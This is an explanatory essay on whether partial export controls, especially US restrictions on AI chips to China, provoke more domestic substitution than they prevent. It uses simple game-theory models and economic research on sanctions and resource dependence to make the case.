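# When partial restriction provokes more than it prevents in technology competition

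## What a partial restriction is and what the backfire claim says

Governments have often tried to keep a technology from a rival by forbidding their own firms to sell it. Few such bans are complete. A partial restriction denies the rival only some of the technology or some of its suppliers, or lasts only for a while. Critics argue that such a restriction can be worse than none, because it prompts the rival to build its own version without slowing it much in the meantime. Most of the current argument concerns chips for artificial intelligence.

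The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, admitted to a Senate committee that smugglers had still got computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the leak occurred "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (AP, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022.) The central estimate is about a third of all China's AI computing power. Beijing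 has also been drafting a five-year plan, worth about $295 billion, for a national network of data centres running on 80% Chinese-made technology (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, questions whether Chinese factories can make enough chips to fill those data centres.

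An export control is a law or regulation that limits what a country's firms and citizens may transfer abroad. American controls cover software and information as well as goods, and some apply to transfers to foreigners inside the United States, as the Washington think tank FDD notes in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025). The restricting state is the government that imposes the control, and the target is the country, including its firms, that this government wants to hold back.

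Denial has to be measured in two ways. Announced denial is the share of the target's supply that the rules forbid. Effective denial is the share the target loses once smugglers, loopholes and other sellers have made up some of the difference. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had bought legally or made at home about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so smuggling added a little over half that amount.

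A substitute is the target's own version of the restricted good, which usually arrives later and is worse at first. Epoch AI estimates that the most powerful AI chip the Chinese company Huawei makes in 2026 has about half the performance of the H100. Leverage is the restricting state's power to cut supply later, and it lasts only as long as the target needs to buy. The economist Marco Macchiavelli therefore argues in *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?* that controls are "a self-inflicted wound" for a country that wants to keep its leverage. FDD answers that Beijing was never going to leave Washington with any leverage, citing Chinese state guidance that warned firms off American chips even after the US government had licensed sales again in August 2025.

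### Four ways to be partial

Most controls are partial in level, meaning they restrict only what exceeds a threshold. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted chips above certain technical limits. It tightened the rules a year later, and in 2024 Nvidia released the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with them. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, around 220,000 H100-equivalents, before Washington restricted that chip too. Thresholds can also rise. A rule of January 2026 lets officials license sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, case by case. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (IFP, 2026) estimates that this could mean sales of up to a million chips.

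A restriction's coverage is the set of goods and sellers it applies to. Until November 2026, American rules governed the shipping of chips to China but generally let a Chinese company rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre. The Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS (2026), then issued a remote-access rule that requires licences for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, and for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Foreign sellers were the other gap. China could buy the machines that print circuits on silicon from the Netherlands and Japan, so Washington had to bring both governments into its controls, and even then the three sets of rules did not fully match, according to CSIS's *The True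 Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study of the chip-equipment industry.

Poor enforcement differs from a loophole because somebody breaks the rule. Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the December hearing, listed both together when he cited "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), though most of the remote access was legal when it happened. The distinction matters because officials can close a loophole by redrafting the rule, whereas stopping smuggling takes inspectors with access to the shipments. Huang testified that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the Justice Department is investigating, had blocked some of Nvidia's checks on its shipments, and that Nvidia then stopped selling to it. He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled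 anything.

A restriction can also be partial in duration. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, and Beijing then began restricting H20 imports itself. In December 2025, President Trump announced that the stronger H200 could also go to China. Castro (2026) argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that companies cannot build large businesses on technology that may become unavailable with the next rule change, so many Chinese firms have invested in alternatives they control.

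A restriction can have this effect before it exists. In 2019 the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its factories, with more than 800 people working on it full time at the company and its suppliers. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, but according to CSIS, the company feared future ones. Other Chinese chipmakers instead stockpiled foreign machines, buying so far ahead that many were probably still uninstalled in 2024.

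The four kinds of partiality therefore create a difference between the loss a target expects and the loss it suffers, which would be the same under a complete and permanent ban. The backfire argument depends on this difference. Suppose that the rules forbid 80% of a target's supply and smugglers bring back half of that, so effective denial is 40%. The target's planners may still prepare for a loss of 100% if they expect the restricting state to close the remaining gaps within a few years. They will pay for a substitute if the loss they expect reaches the trigger level, at which a substitute becomes worth paying for, but how much they slow down depends on the loss they actually suffer.

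### Spur and backfire

The claim that partial restriction backfires is that the restriction makes the target try harder and doesn't slow it enough to cancel the extra effort. A spur is an increase in the target's effort, in spending, patents or factories, that the restriction causes. A backfire happens when the target ends up, over the period judged, with more of the restricted capability than it would have had without the restriction. People often treat proof of a spur as proof of a backfire.

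There is fairly good evidence that export controls spurred Chinese chipmaking. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, collects it. Chinese suppliers' share of their home market for chipmaking tools rose from about 10 to 15% before the controls tightened to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. The mechanism is also plausible. The government had pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, but they were slow to do so because foreign chips were better. Fear of losing access to foreign chips gave them their own reason to switch.

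Market share is a poor measure of backfire, though. Suppose a country uses 100 units of computing power a year and makes 20 of them itself. A ban cuts its imports from 80 to 20, and its own factories raise output to 30. The home share triples from 20% to 60%, but the country has half as much computing power as before. Forecasts for 2026 also show how much share and quantity can differ. The market-research firm TrendForce projects that Chinese suppliers will take half of China's AI-chip market that year, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

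Effort is also a poor guide to results because a restriction that raises effort may take away what the effort needs. Research spending at China's eight largest listed makers of chip equipment grew very fast both before and after the American controls, though the growth rate eased after 2021. CSIS suggests an explanation but warns that the data cannot settle it. The controls of 2018 to 2020 made Chinese officials and firms want their own equipment industry, but left that industry free to buy foreign parts and hire foreign experts. The controls of 2022 and 2023 cut off the parts and experts when the desire for independence was already near its peak. If CSIS is right, the earlier controls spurred China's effort but barely slowed its progress, while the later ones slowed its progress and added little to the effort. YMTC is an awkward example of backfire. It started early and assigned many people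 to the problem, but CSIS finds that American controls reversed Chinese progress in its field, flash memory, at least for a time.

Both sides also need to agree on which capability they are counting. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* holds that the chip controls were always about AI and the computing power it requires, and only secondarily about the semiconductor industry. On that view, a wave of new Chinese factories making older chips for cars and washing machines is not a backfire. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell work from the same facts but count those factories among the unwelcome results.

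### Compared with what, and by when

Backfire is defined relative to what the target would have done without the restriction, which has to be estimated because a before-and-after comparison does not show it. China would have made a large self-sufficiency effort in any case. A government roadmap of September 2015 already called for Chinese firms to supply half of the country's equipment for making 90-to-32-nanometre chips before 2020, and for China to build the most advanced type of lithography machine before 2030. State funding followed. Attributing all Chinese chip spending since 2018 to the controls would therefore include spending that would have happened without them.

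Official targets would make a bad baseline too, because China beats some and falls far short of others. China planned to meet 70% of its chip demand from domestic production by the end of 2025 but reached only about 30%. Chinese toolmakers, however, passed their 2025 target of 30% of the home market.

The harder part of the baseline is foreign help. Without a restriction, the target keeps buying from foreign suppliers and learns from them. Equipment makers trained Chinese engineers to run their machines and sometimes did contract research for them. CSIS compares this with electric cars, where Tesla built up a network of local suppliers in Shanghai that now also serve its Chinese competitors, and with solar panels, where the United States imposed no export controls and China came to dominate. These cases show that a target can advance without being restricted, but, as CSIS acknowledges, they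 can't prove that controls would have stopped anyone. Solar equipment is also much simpler than chip equipment. On the other hand, as long as Chinese buyers could get foreign chips, they bought little from domestic suppliers, who therefore got little practice. Free trade gives the target's industry know-how but takes away customers, and the net effect is an empirical question whose answer can differ for each good.

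Whether the controls appear to have worked can depend on the period judged. Chinese chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022, and Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell connect the fall with the controls, although the October rules came in nine months into that year. Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030 is better evidence of short-run slowing. Huawei's main hope of escaping its manufacturing limits is a method of stacking circuits vertically, which reaches its AI chips only in 2030. Someone who judges the controls in 2028 will probably conclude that they slowed China, but might not conclude that in 2035. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026), the debate has already moved from whether the controls can contain China to how long they can delay it.

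### What the restriction is for

How long is long enough depends on the purpose. ECFR's *Signal, constrain, and coerce* distinguishes European sanctions that warn of further action from those that prevent the other side from doing something and those that impose costs to gain a bargaining position. For technology, Goswami's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* lists long-term denial, short delays meant to bring a country to negotiate, and graded schemes in between. The political scientist Francesco Giumelli argues in *The purposes of targeted sanctions* (2016) that asking only whether the target changed its behaviour has misled much of the debate. A control that leaves Beijing's policies unchanged may still have slowed a weapons programme.

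Delay is the aim least vulnerable to backfire. It succeeds if the target gets the technology later than it otherwise would have, so spurring the target's own development does harm only if the target makes up the lost time before the period ends. Coercion is much more fragile, because a threat to cut off supply works only while the target depends on that supply, and even a mediocre substitute lets the target refuse. The same control can therefore succeed at delay while using up the leverage that coercion needs. The two aims also conflict in practice. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman, replying to Macchiavelli, deplore Washington's decision to relax chip restrictions after China eased its curbs on rare earths, because it made a security measure look negotiable. An official who valued the chips mainly as something to trade would have seen that bargain as the purpose of the restrictions.

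A restriction can send a strong signal while denying its target very little. When Washington banned sales of American chips to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in April 2018, the ban covered one firm, but China's leaders treated it as a turning point that justified the drive for self-reliance. Restrictions that cause great alarm but cut off little supply are the most likely to backfire.

Keeping technology from a rival's armed forces also raises a problem of quantity. FDD argues that smuggled chips come in batches too small and irregular for training large AI models, which need thousands of matching chips for weeks. That is a reasonable defence of controls meant to cause delay, but a weaker one if an army needs only a few hundred chips, since sellers on the Chinese grey market have described orders of 200 or 300 at a time. Rostoum complains in *US Chips and China* that the United States has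 not settled on one aim and has never said whether it means to slow China or to compete alongside it.

Castro, like Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, argues that the chip controls are backfiring because they delay China only temporarily while encouraging a Chinese industry that will last. FDD, Girishankar and Borman argue that the controls work because even leaky ones raise China's costs and give the United States more time. Girishankar and Borman add that this time is valuable only if the United States uses it well.

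## When a denied country builds its own supply

A small game between the restricting state and the target illustrates when a partial restriction backfires. Its numbers are made up and don't describe any particular chip or country.

### What the target loses and gains

Without restrictions, the target buys 100 units of the good a year, which is all foreign makers can spare, though it could use more. The restricting state moves first and decides how much to deny. If effective denial is d percent, imports fall to 100 − d units a year. The target then decides whether to build a substitute. If it starts building when the restriction begins in year 0, its own factories add 40 units a year from year 5.

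Chips that arrive later are worth less to the target than chips it has now. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a unit that arrives next year counts as 0.9 of a unit today, and one that arrives in two years counts as 0.81. A steady flow that continues indefinitely is worth ten times its yearly amount, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. An unrestricted target that gets 100 units a year therefore has a discounted total of 1,000 units.

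Denying d percent of the target's supply takes away 10d units. A substitute would be worth 400 units if it started at once, but multiplying by 0.9 for each year of the five-year wait reduces that to 236. A target that faces the restriction and builds the substitute ends up with 1,000 − 10d + 236 units. This exceeds 1,000 only if d is below 23.6, so the restriction backfires only if it takes away less than about a quarter of the target's supply.

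| Effective denial | Total if the target builds | Total if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,236 | 1,000 |
| 15% | 1,086 | 850 |
| 30% | 936 | 700 |
| 60% | 636 | 400 |
| 100% | 236 | 0 |

At 15% denial, the target ends up with 86 units more than it would have had without the restriction. At 60%, it builds the same factories but ends up with little more than half of what it would have had. Under a total ban, it has only what those factories make.

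The tenfold multiplier applies to both the loss and the gain, so it cancels out. The restriction then backfires only if d is smaller than the substitute's yearly output multiplied by 0.9 once for every year of building. If building takes ten years instead of five, the limit drops from 23.6% to 13.9%. If the factories make 80 units instead of 40, it rises to 47.2%. Restrictions are therefore most likely to backfire on goods that the target can copy quickly and make in quantity.

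The limit also depends on how long the restriction lasts. If the restricting state lifts it after five years and the target still finishes its factories, any denial below 57.7% backfires. Under a two-year total ban, the target loses 190 units but gains 236. Under a permanent denial of 15%, the target is still one unit short after ten years and moves ahead in the eleventh.

### When building is worth the money

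A target will build a substitute only if it is worth more than it costs, and a substitute is worth more to a target that is short of supply. Suppose that the target puts its first units each year to their best uses, so the value of each additional unit falls steadily, from 2 for the first to 1 for the hundredth and 0.6 for the 140th.

Without a restriction, the substitute would raise the target's supply from 100 units a year to 140. The extra units would be worth 0.8 each on average, or 32 a year, which comes to 189 over all future years after the five-year wait. Under 60% denial, the same factories would raise supply from 40 units to 80, and the extra units would be worth 1.4 each, or 331 in total. Each percentage point of denial therefore adds about 2.4 to the value of the substitute. If the programme costs 260, the target breaks even when it expects to lose 30% of its supply, which is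 its trigger level.

A backfire now requires the target to expect a loss of at least 30% but actually lose less than 23.6%. A target that forecasts correctly can't do both, so it can produce a backfire only if the programme is cheaper, costing between 189 and about 245. Below 189, the target would have built without any restriction. Above 245, the loss that triggers building is higher than 23.6%, so the target builds only when it is losing too much to come out ahead. Other numbers would move this range, but it has a lower and an upper limit whenever scarcity makes each unit more valuable.

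A backfire can also leave both sides worse off. At 15% denial, the target has paid 260 for a substitute worth only 224 to it, and the restricting state faces a rival with more units than before.

The factories make nothing before year 5, so the target's decision to build depends on the denial it expects from then on, and today's shortage matters only as evidence of that. Harstad and Liski (2012), in *Games and Resources*, reach a similar result for a buyer of a natural resource who can pay for research into an alternative. The buyer spends more on research the scarcer it expects the resource to be later, so a seller who saves more of its stock for later discourages the research, even though it sells less now. A severe restriction that the target expects to end soon may therefore provoke less building than a mild one it expects to tighten.

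### Reacting to the announcement or to the shortage

States often enforce their restrictions loosely, for reasons of cost and politics. If a state announces 60% denial but enforces only a quarter of it, effective denial is 15%. A target that believes the announcement expects a substitute to be worth 331, spends 260 building it, and ends up with 1,086 units. A target that goes by the shortage it actually experiences expects the substitute to be worth 224, doesn't build it, and ends up with 850. The restricting state would do much better to announce 15% and enforce all of it.

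Whether half-enforcement backfires therefore depends on who in the target country is deciding. A government has good reasons to respond to the announced restrictions, even if they are poorly enforced. It has to plan for a war or a crisis, when the restricting state would probably close the loopholes. By then it would be too late to start building factories. It can also read the published rules, but it has no published figures for smuggling. Chinese officials can see, for example, how quickly Washington has expanded its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American goods. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, Washington added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year from 2014 to 2018, and 264 in 2024. Many were listed for helping Russia evade controls, but the growing list also signalled that Washington distrusted broad parts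 of Chinese industry.

A firm that can get smuggled chips that work better than domestic ones will lose business in the short term if it switches before its competitors do. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese firms whose imports fell sharply under a 2007 American rule raised their research spending by 49.1%. That fits the idea that firms react to shortages, but the rule and the shortage came together, so the finding can't separate their effects. The memory-chip maker YMTC is an exception, since it began replacing American technology before any significant control applied to it.

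If only the government reacts, the substitute may sell poorly. The government can pay for factories, but firms that still have smuggled chips won't want to buy what the factories make. If firms take only 20 of the 40 units, the target ends up with 968 at 15% denial, and the restriction no longer backfires. The government can push firms to buy domestic chips by restricting imports itself, as Beijing did with Nvidia's H20, which creates the shortage that the foreign restriction didn't.

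### What the target would have built anyway

The calculation so far has compared the restricted target with one that never builds its own supply, which is unrealistic for a country like China. Suppose instead that the target's baseline programme would have delivered the same 40 units a year from year 8, and that the restriction only brings the date forward to year 5.

The unrestricted target now has 1,172 units, because a substitute that starts in year 8 is worth 172. The restriction therefore adds only 64 units of substitute supply, and it backfires only if d is below 6.4%. At 15% denial the target still ends up with 1,086 units, but this is now 86 fewer than without the restriction, instead of 86 more as before.

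The result depends heavily on the baseline date, which is the date the factories would have opened without the control. If that date is year 6, the limit is 2.4%. Critics and defenders of a control can therefore agree on how much supply the target lost and when its factories opened, but still disagree about whether the control backfired, because they assume different baseline dates.

### When the substitute only replaces imports

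The game also assumes that the target's own units add to its imports. This is reasonable for computing power, because a country that wants more of it can use both foreign and domestic chips. It is less reasonable for a good that the target needs only in a fixed amount, such as a chemical for factories that are already running at capacity.

If the target has no use for more than 100 units a year, it can never end up with more than it had, so backfire in the strict sense is impossible. At 15% denial, it runs short for five years, then fills the gap with its own product and ends up with a total of 939 units. The harm to the restricting state comes in other ways.

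Once the target's factories are open, the restricting country loses leverage, because a complete cut-off would leave the target with 40 units a year instead of none.

The restricting state also loses sales. The target's factories can make 40 units but the gap is only 15, so the other 25 can replace legal imports. The restricting state's firms then sell 60 units a year instead of 85. Over all future years they lose 298 units of sales, about twice the 150 they would have lost from the denial alone. Such losses can be large in practice. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a report that export restrictions would cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in a single quarter. Critics of the controls add that lost revenue means less money for research, so the restricting state would eventually lose its lead. The evidence for that claim is weaker, and the same paper cites a CSIS study of thirty firms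 that found no harm to innovation.

The target could instead keep importing 85 units and sell its spare 25 to other countries. This could do more damage than the lost sales to the target, because those countries, including others that the restricting state wants to hold back, would have a second seller.

### Two sensible choices for the restricting state

A restricting state that wants the target to have as few units as possible can do worse by denying more. Each additional percentage point of denial takes 10 units from the target's total, but at the trigger level the target starts to build its own, and its total jumps by 236 before falling again. If the trigger level is 30%, the target has 710 units at 29% denial and 926 at 31%.

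Once denial passes the 30% trigger, the restricting state has to reach 53.6% before the target is back down to the 700 units it would have had just below the trigger. Any level in between is worse for the restricting state than stopping just below 30%. Its two sensible choices are therefore to deny slightly less than the trigger level or to deny as much as it can.

Whether the state should stay below the trigger or deny everything depends mostly on how much it can deny. If foreign sellers outside its control supply half of the market, it can't reach 53.6%, and it should stay below the trigger. If it controls nearly all the supply and can stop smuggling, it should deny everything.

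A baseline programme makes complete denial more attractive. If the target's factories would have opened in year 8 anyway, crossing the trigger gives it only 64 more units, and complete denial is the better choice if the state can deny more than 36.4%. Complete denial is also more attractive to a state that cares only about the next five years, since the substitute adds nothing in that time. It is less attractive to a state that cares about leverage and future sales, because both last longer if the target never builds.

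The restricting state has to guess the trigger level. If it could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, a careful state would stop at 20%, which leaves the target with 800 units and makes complete denial look better by comparison. A state that guesses wrong and crosses the trigger has little reason to hold back afterwards. Once the target has spent the money, moderation no longer prevents anything unless it persuades the target to abandon half-built factories.

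Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024), in *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, find a similar curve for the restricting state's income instead of the target's supply. They study policies that make a foreign industry less productive, as American controls on chipmaking tools and staff do to China's. If the damage is slight, the foreign country keeps making the goods at a higher cost, and buyers in the restricting state pay more. If the damage is complete, production moves to the restricting state and wages there rise relative to those abroad, which can outweigh the higher cost. They estimate that in semiconductors, partial damage would lower American real income, while either complete damage or an improvement in foreign productivity would raise it.

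That supports the case for avoiding partial restriction, but national income is a different aim from limiting a rival's capability. The foreign country in this model is also passive, so it doesn't build anything in response.

A model of export controls by Jiho Yoon and colleagues seems to point the other way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises it as finding that the strictest controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while lax ones let buyers get round them. The best controls have calibrated enforcement and keep compliance costs manageable. In the game above, however, a total ban spurs the target just as much as a 60% denial does, but leaves it with far less. Whether a strict control backfires therefore depends on how much supply it takes away as well as on how much innovation it provokes.

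### Selling enough to keep a rival from building

Long before chip controls, economists studied the choice to keep restrictions mild enough not to provoke a substitute, mostly in markets where a seller wants to keep a customer or a competitor from developing one. Gallini (1984), in *Deterrence by market sharing*, considers an established firm with a patented technology and a rival that could do research to get its own. The established firm may choose to license its patent to the rival, giving up part of its market so that the rival has less reason to pay for research.

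Defenders of chip sales to China make much the same argument, but it only partly applies. The firms in Gallini's model care about profit, and the licence fee pays the established firm for the business it gives up. A fee can't compensate a government that fears what its rival will do with the technology.

The size of the technological gap between the two sides also matters. *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation* (Gallini and Winter, 1985) models two firms that compete in research and can license technology to each other. The option to license discourages research when one firm's costs are much lower than the other's, but encourages it when their costs are close. If the same holds between countries, selling to a rival that is far behind will keep it dependent, while selling to one that has nearly caught up may encourage it to develop its own technology.

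*Strategic resource dependence* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2011) has the closest equivalent to the trigger level in the game. In its model, a seller owns a resource that will run out, and a buyer can switch to a substitute that takes time to build. Harold Hotelling's standard theory (1931) predicts that sales fall and prices rise as a resource runs out, but Gerlagh and Liski find that sales rise until the buyer decides to switch. As the stock shrinks, the buyer runs a greater risk of being left with nothing while it builds, so the seller has to offer more each year to persuade it to wait, in effect keeping it just below its trigger level.

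In *Cake-Eating with Private Information* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2014), the buyer doesn't know how much the seller has left, and it builds its own supply as soon as the seller's supply falls below a certain threshold. The buyer's government makes this decision because individual consumers are too small to influence the seller. Because the buyer could be cut off suddenly, it demands more generous supply as compensation for the risk. The same reasoning applies to technology restrictions, although the target is mainly uncertain about the restricting state's intentions rather than how much it has left to sell. A state with a record of changing its rules has to sell more than a reliable one would to keep the target from building its own supply.

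Gerlagh and Liski use Chilean nitrate to illustrate the danger of losing a customer for good. Chile was the world's only supplier of natural nitrate, a fertiliser, for four decades until the 1920s. After the German chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed a way to make synthetic nitrogen, buyers took more than a decade to switch, but they then switched completely and left Chile with a large amount of easily mined nitrate that nobody wanted. Oil sellers worry about the same thing. Adel al-Jubeir, an adviser to the Saudi crown prince, warned in 2007 that high prices "encourage the development of alternative energy sources".

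Sellers may not be able to delay the switch this way if the substitute improves with use. *Strategic Resource Dependence with Learning-by-Doing in the Substitute* (Bahel and Chakravorty, 2020) adds this effect to Gerlagh and Liski's setting. The substitute is solar power, whose cost falls as the buyer builds more panels. Oil sales no longer rise over time, and if the learning effect is strong enough, the buyer goes straight to solar power even though oil is cheaper.

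Learning may not be responsible for the difference, because Bahel and Chakravorty also drop the building delay. At one point they give that as the reason oil sales don't rise, though elsewhere they say their results survive when they put the delay back in. The point about early switching is still relevant to chips, because chipmakers learn a great deal from production. A target that counts on its costs falling will start building at a lower expected denial than the trigger calculation above suggests.

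### Bans that bring in new sellers

In the game, the target builds the substitute at home. A substitute can also come from a third country, in which case a temporary ban may permanently harm the seller. Park (2021) studies this possibility in *A Model of the Chip War*, which is based on Japan's 2019 curbs on materials for South Korean chipmakers.

One firm supplies a crucial input to two buyers. Two other firms could make an inferior version, but they would first have to invest in better technology, and any buyer would have to adapt its factories to the new input. They stay out because the leading firm can undercut them. The leading firm's government then forbids it to sell to one of the buyers for one period. Since it can no longer compete for that buyer, a new supplier enters and shares the cost of investment with the buyer. When the ban ends, those costs are already paid and the new supplier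 stays. The leading firm loses all its profit from the banned buyer and some of its profit from the other, which can now bargain for a lower price. Both buyers end up better off than before the ban.

A longer ban can be worse for the leading firm because it gives new suppliers more time to recover their investment, which may make entry worthwhile for firms that could not have entered during a short ban. In industries such as chipmaking, where large factories have much lower unit costs, the ban also gives newcomers enough orders to reach an efficient size.

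Park finds the opposite if the suppliers act together. If the leading firm merges or partners with every firm that could enter, or their governments make a deal, the banned buyer loses all its profit during the ban and gains nothing afterwards. The restricting state therefore has to win over nearly all potential suppliers, including the firms or countries that would earn the most by selling to the target.

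Some of this result comes from simplifying assumptions. The leading firm has no production costs in the model, so competition after the ban drives prices to zero, which greatly exaggerates the leader's losses. Park also concedes that a leader with better technology would probably drive the newcomers out eventually. The newcomers' product must be good enough at the start for the buyer to profit from it, and no firm may meet that standard for the most advanced chipmaking machines. Park measures profits, so the model can't show whether the target ends up with more of the technology.

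In Park's model, the threat of a ban doesn't make the buyer switch suppliers. The buyer uses the possibility of switching to get a lower price, and the leading firm agrees because it would rather earn less than lose the customer. New suppliers enter only when supply is actually cut off. YMTC behaved differently, perhaps because a discount can't protect a buyer from a foreign government's decisions. Park's result probably holds best for firms that think a ban is unlikely or expect it to be short.

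### Influencing a rival's research through future prices

A restricting state can also use prices instead of a ban to influence the target's decision to innovate. In *Technological rivalry and optimal dynamic policy in an open economy*, Bai, Jin and Lu (2025) study which taxes and subsidies a country should use if it knows that they affect research abroad. In their basic model, markets work efficiently, countries improve their technology only through research, and the foreign government does nothing. A government normally has no reason to intervene in such an economy, but Bai and colleagues find that it does when it can influence a foreign country's research.

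The best policy depends on whether the government can keep its promises. If it can, it sets a schedule of export taxes that makes its goods expensive for foreigners now and relatively cheaper later. Foreign firms then expect less profit from inventions that will compete with the cheaper goods. Interest rates abroad also rise, which makes research more expensive to finance. Foreign firms therefore do less research and produce more with the technology they have.

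This promise is hard to keep. When the time comes, the government would gain by keeping its goods expensive, and foreign firms know this. If a government can't commit itself, its export taxes can affect only present prices. Bai and colleagues find that such a government should subsidise research at home instead, which changes foreign wages and interest rates and so makes research less attractive abroad.

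This result shows a second problem with staying below the trigger level, besides uncertainty about where that level is. The target must believe that supply will still be available when its factories would have opened, and a restricting state that has tightened its rules several times will have trouble convincing it of that. Subsidies for the restricting state's own industry don't depend on the target's trust. Bai and colleagues find that if the foreign government retaliates, the best tariffs are lower and both countries lose, but the basic mechanism remains.

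Their model leaves out the possibility that a country learns from the goods it buys. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2024) include it in *Optimal Trade Policy with International Technology Diffusion* and find that exports can improve the buyer's technology. Selling to a rival may then discourage its research but also improve its technology, and the restricting state has to work out which effect is larger. Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026) find a related conflict in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, where the best American tariffs on China balance slowing the spread of technology against maintaining innovation in the United States.

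## Why restricting states enforce halfway

In the game above, a restricting state can sensibly either stay just below the target's trigger level or deny as much as possible. Real governments often settle in between, partly because they consider their own firms when deciding how hard to enforce, since every shipment that inspectors stop is a sale that a domestic firm loses.

Suppose that firms lobby harder the more sales they lose, so the cost to the government rises faster than the denial. Let a denial of d percent cost the government d² ÷ 8, in the same units as the target's supply, so that a 20% denial costs 50 and a 40% denial costs 200. The government wants to minimize the target's total supply plus this cost. If it overlooks that the target might build a substitute, it will choose 40%, expecting to leave the target with 600 units. But 40% is above the trigger level of 30%, so the target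 builds a substitute and ends up with 836. Stopping at 29% would have left the target with 710 units and cost the government about 105 instead of 200.

### A government and its own firms

Bapat and Kwon (2015), in *When Are Sanctions Effective?*, also treat enforcement as a choice. They model economic sanctions in general. A government threatens sanctions to win a concession from a target country, where a firm from the government's own country competes with foreign firms. If the target holds out, the government decides whether to impose the sanctions and whether to enforce them against its own firm. Strict enforcement puts pressure on the target but loses the firm customers to its competitors, so the government is often tempted to impose sanctions without enforcing them, and the target can foresee this.

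Bapat and Kwon find that sanctions are more likely to succeed when the sanctioning state's firm has a moderate share of the target's market. Suppose the target buys 100 units a year and will concede if refusing would leave it at least 20 units short. Foreign competitors can raise their sales by half, and the government will enforce a ban only if its firm loses no more than 60 units of sales. The ban then works only if the firm supplies between about 47 and 60 units. Below that range, competitors can replace enough of the lost supply for the target to refuse, and above it, the government won't enforce the ban.

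| Firm's market share | Sales the firm would lose | Units the target would lose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 0 | The government enforces, but competitors fill the gap |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | The government enforces and the target gives way |
| 90% | 90 | 85 | The government doesn't enforce and the target holds out |

The result in the last row depends on enforcement being all or nothing. If the government could stop at 60 units of lost sales, competitors would replace only 5 of them and the target would still be 55 units short. A dominant supplier can therefore do a lot of damage with a badly enforced ban. This matters for AI chips because American firms have few foreign competitors.

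The model also implies that governments are likely to impose sanctions only when conditions don't favour success. Selection would produce this pattern, because targets that expect strict enforcement give way to the threat, and the sanctions governments then impose are mostly ones the target expects to survive. Bapat and Kwon tested their predictions on the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data, which cover threats as well as imposed sanctions. Studies of technology restrictions rarely have such data. Without them, studies miss the cases where a rival changed course because of a threat, which makes restrictions look less effective than they are.

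Success here means the target makes a concession, so the result applies more to restrictions meant to coerce than to those meant to delay.

Estimates of how much restrictions hurt firms in the country that imposes them range from negligible to substantial, but more trade is now at stake. The share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, according to *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau. The firms that export controlled products also vary greatly in size, and a few large firms can organise lobbying more easily than many small ones.

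### Partners that drop out

When foreign competitors can supply what a state restricts, the state can try to recruit their governments, but it then depends on their enforcement as well as its own. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000) starts from the puzzle that sanctions with more international support seemed to work no better than sanctions imposed by one country, and in some studies worked worse.

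Bargaining might explain this, because governments may look for partners mainly in disputes where the target will never give way, or a coalition may unite around a principle that leaves no room for compromise. The other possible explanation is weak enforcement, since private traders can evade the sanctions and partner governments can lift theirs.

Drezner tested these explanations on about 110 sanctions cases from 1914 to 1990. The evidence for the bargaining explanations was weak. Cooperation had no clear link with territorial disputes or with hostility between the two countries, and sanctions that appealed to sovereignty didn't last longer. Evasion by traders didn't explain the puzzle either, since the target lost about 1% of its national income when the main sanctioning country acted alone and 3.6% when other countries cooperated strongly. Yet for the same economic damage, more cooperation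 went with fewer concessions, except when an international organisation backed the sanctions, in which case cooperation helped.

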